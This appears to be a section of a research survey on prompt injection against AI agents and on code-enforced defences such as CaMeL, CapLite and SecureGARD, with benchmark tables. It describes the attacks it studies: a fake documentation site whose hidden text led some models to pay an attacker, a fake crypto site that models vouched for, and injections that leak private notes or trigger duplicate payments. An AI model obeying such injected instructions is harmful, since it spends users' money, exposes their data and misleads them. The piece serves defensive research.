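Attackers can also lure agents to their own sites. In 2026 the security firm Zscaler found fake websites that tried to make AI agents spend money. The firm's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one that posed as documentation for a Python library, with keywords that helped it rank in searches for error messages. Text placed outside the visible page instructed agents to fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The site repeated the offer in structured metadata, a format meant for search engines, and accepted cards or cryptocurrency.

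Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The two Llama models are far too large to count as small. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a flagship model, while Gemini 3 Flash is in a cheaper tier and its size is unknown.

The result shows that larger models can follow injections too. It isn't evidence that small models are safer, because a weak model may have failed to find the instruction or use the payment tool. It also doesn't show that the scam worked on real users, because the payments the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received were larger than the amounts the site requested.

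The agent in the test had no spending limit, although a limit might not have helped. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen payments of $1 to $5 to stay within typical limits. A $20 cap on each payment would have allowed the $3 licence, but a rule allowing payments only to recipients the user had named would have blocked it, even if the backbone model tried to pay.

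### CaMeL and other limits enforced by code

Several defences apply rules like this to every tool call. In CaMeL, a planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text when the program needs it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where every value came from. It then checks each tool call against policies that depend on where the data came from (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

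Suppose the user asks an assistant to send an agenda to the address in Priya's latest message. The program fetches the message, has the second model extract the address and calls the email tool. An injection in the message can't add another call, because the program was written before the message was fetched. The injection could still make the second model extract the wrong address, so the interpreter labels the address as coming from the message and checks a policy on whether a value from that source may be a recipient.

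In three other defences, the model writes a different kind of control, which code then enforces. In Progent, it writes a policy listing which tool calls the agent may make. In IPIGuard, it plans a graph of tool calls before reading any results. In DRIFT, it writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their parameters. If the model writes a policy that allows payments to anyone, the code will allow those payments.

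### Whether small models can write their own limits

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can write these controls well enough. They used 15 open models, 13 with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and two larger ones for comparison. Each model filled every role in each defence. They ran 929 AgentDojo attacks on each model, or 13,935 per defence, all with the same fixed template. The last row is for their own design, CapLite, in which the model writes no controls.

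| Defence | What the model writes | Models with a successful attack (of 15) | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Utility, no attack (%) | Utility, under attack (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15 | 2,322 | 59.4 | 50.2 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy | 14 | 676 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of calls | 13 | 435 | 40.1 | 35.7 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A sequence and checklist | 11 | 214 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 28,100 |
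| CaMeL | A program | 3 | 20 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | No controls | 0 | 0 | 28.1 | 29.0 | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT stopped 71%, 81% and 91%, respectively, of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, although they let attacks through on most of the models. But on Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks rose from 33 without a defence to 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. IPIGuard's planning structure may have helped a weak model complete attacks it would otherwise have failed to carry out.

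Some of the apparent successes are also due to the models' weakness. DRIFT let no attacks through on four models, but those models completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of the user's tasks under attack.

CaMeL let very few attacks succeed, but the small models often couldn't write a working program. On eight of the 15 models, the final program failed to run in more than 15% of episodes. Granite-4.2-8B had the highest failure rate, at 68%, and often returned no code. CaMeL gave models up to ten rounds to repair their programs, which helps explain its high token use.

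Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't write better controls. Their results for Progent support this within the Qwen3 family, where Progent's policies let through 44% of the otherwise successful attacks on the 1.7B model and 47% on the 32B model. CaMeL is an exception in the Gemma 4 family, where the share of episodes without a runnable program fell from 22.9% on the smallest model to 3.3% on the 12B model.

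The test may also understate how well small models can work. Xu and colleagues turned off written reasoning and limited most calls to 2,048 tokens, which could make it harder to write a correct program. They also didn't test a mixed design, in which a large model writes the program and a small model reads the data. CaMeL's planner sees the request but not the emails, so a developer could in principle use a large remote model to write the program and keep the emails on the user's device.

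### CapLite

CapLite avoids the problem by taking its rules from the tool descriptions and the user's request, neither of which an attacker can change. One small model fills all the model roles, but code makes every security decision.

1. Code sorts the tools into those that read and those that write, meaning tools that change or send something. It uses verbs in each tool's name and description, such as "get" or "send", and blocks any tool it can't classify. It also marks the arguments that decide whom or what a write affects, such as recipients, amounts and web addresses.
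2. The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions and plans up to ten calls. It can leave placeholders for details it has to look up. After this step, nothing can add another write.
3. The model gathers information with up to ten read-only calls. Code blocks any call to a web address that the user did not give.
4. For each placeholder, code extracts possible values from the tool results and the model picks one. If the argument decides whom or what the write affects, the choice includes only values that also appear in the request. The model writes free text, such as the body of an email, itself.
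5. Before each write, code checks that no placeholder remains and that every marked argument exactly matches a value in the request. If a check fails, the remaining writes don't run.
6. The model writes the final answer for the user.

When a necessary recipient or amount appears only in a tool result, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. If $G(q)$ is the set of values in the request $q$, and $K$ is the set of values the user has confirmed, every marked argument $v$ of every write that runs satisfies

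$$v \in G(q)\cup K$$

The plan for summarising ten emails contains no writes, so an injected instruction to forward the bank statement can't succeed even if the model fully accepts it. This is why CapLite's zero successes in 13,935 attacks are stronger evidence than a low success rate would be for a trained model. They show that the software enforces the rules, and the rules exclude this type of attack.

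Xu and colleagues also retested eight of the models with parts of the design removed. Without the final check and the filter on values, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the model could add writes after reading tool results, 53 succeeded. With the full design, two attacks written against CapLite also failed in all 272 attempts.

The defended agents did much less useful work. Their average utility under attack was 29.0%, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agents. This average understates the loss for the more capable small models, which lost the most. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.4% to 33.2%, while Qwen3-1.7B, which could do little to begin with, fell only from 14.2% to 13.4%.

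Much of the loss comes from planning before reading. In 43% of the failures that occurred without an attack, the model had planned the wrong writes or left out necessary ones. A fixed plan also can't repeat a step for every item in a list or choose between actions after reading a file. Requests for confirmation accounted for only 8% to 12% of the failures.

Xu and colleagues never answered those requests, so the test doesn't show how the system would perform with a real person. Someone who approved every request without checking it could authorise an attacker's account number.

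### SecureGARD

A defence can keep more utility if it lets the agent establish missing facts instead of stopping. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, translate each tool call into a general action, such as sending an email, and keep a list of facts that the software has verified during the task. Rules state which facts each action needs. For an action $a$, the missing facts are

$$M = \mathrm{Req}(a)\setminus \mathrm{State}$$

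where $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ is the set of required facts and $\mathrm{State}$ is the set already verified. If the action goes beyond what the user's request authorises, the software forbids it. If the action is authorised but facts are missing, it has to wait while the agent looks for them. Otherwise it is ready to run.

In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An email gives an attacker's address as hers, with a claim that someone has already verified it. The software doesn't accept that claim as fact, so it holds the outgoing message. The agent then finds a different address for Dora in the user's contacts, and the software rejects the original call. CapLite would have asked the user, because Dora's address wasn't in the request.

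Xiong and colleagues wrote one basic rule that forbids changes unrelated to the user's goal. They then used a language model to propose more rules from training tasks, checked the proposals, and froze the resulting set before testing. The agent's own model does not write or change the rules.

The table compares the system with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using two small-tier models.

| Backbone | Defence | Utility, no attack (%) | Utility, under attack (%) | ASR (%) |
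|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 67.4 | 37.3 | 27.3 |
| | CaMeL | 30.3 | 33.6 | 0.7 |
| | SecureGARD | 58.8 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | None | 87.3 | 69.9 | 2.8 |
| | CaMeL | 29.1 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| | SecureGARD | 61.4 | 69.8 | 0.0 |

SecureGARD kept the attack success rate at zero with all five backbone models, while utility under attack ranged from 28.0% to 69.8% depending on the model. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often require agents to follow instructions in tool results, CaMeL completed no tasks with either small-tier model. SecureGARD completed 20.0% and 26.7% of tasks with these models when there was no attack, less than half as many as the undefended agents.

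SecureGARD's finding of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than CapLite's because its design doesn't guarantee that result. In 38 of 477 attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the agent proposed an action that served the attacker, and in 26 it carried one out. None of these actions completed the attack, but a partial action could still matter to a user. Even with no successes in 477 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker would have roughly a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

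SecureGARD may have stopped most attacks by cleaning the tool results before the model saw them, rather than through the gate that checks actions. Its software altered at least one tool result in 88.3% of the episodes, but rejected or delayed an attacker's action in only 2.7%.

Looking up missing facts also makes an agent vulnerable if an attacker can write to the source it uses. Xu and colleagues considered letting CapLite accept an identifier from any record whose description matched the user's words. They rejected the idea because 23 of 103 attacks succeeded when the attacker planted a record with a matching description. Xiong and colleagues do not report a similar test of SecureGARD.

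### What these limits cannot stop

CapLite's guarantee covers the agent's actions, but an attacker can also use an injection to change the agent's answer. In one AgentDojo attack, a hotel review asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its reply. With Gemma-4-12B as the backbone, the undefended agent, Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite all repeated the sentence. CaMeL did not, because its planner never read the review. Xu and colleagues exclude the 20 attack cases with this goal from their ASR, so the zero successes don't include them.

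A model's false answer can lead the user to take a harmful action. Zscaler also found a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake as legitimate when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. No model accepted it when the real site was also in the context. Neither mistake involved a tool call that code could have blocked. The danger was that a user who trusted the answer might log in to the fake site.

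An attacker can also misuse an action that the user authorised. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to answer a stranger's email using the user's private notes. The injection makes the reader copy the notes into the reply, and the planner sends it as planned. The recipient and the action are both correct, and CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so its rules would not prevent this leak. A system that tracks where data came from, as CaMeL does, can block the reply if its policy forbids sending private notes to that person.

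Rules about recipients leave a similar gap for payments. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a limit that allows payments only to listed accounts. This limit stops an injected bill that requests payment to the attacker, but not one that makes the agent pay a listed company twice.

The marketing email that tries to hide a deadline combines both kinds of attack. If the user asked only for a summary, CapLite would stop the agent from marking the deadline message as read, but it could not stop the model from leaving the deadline out of the summary.
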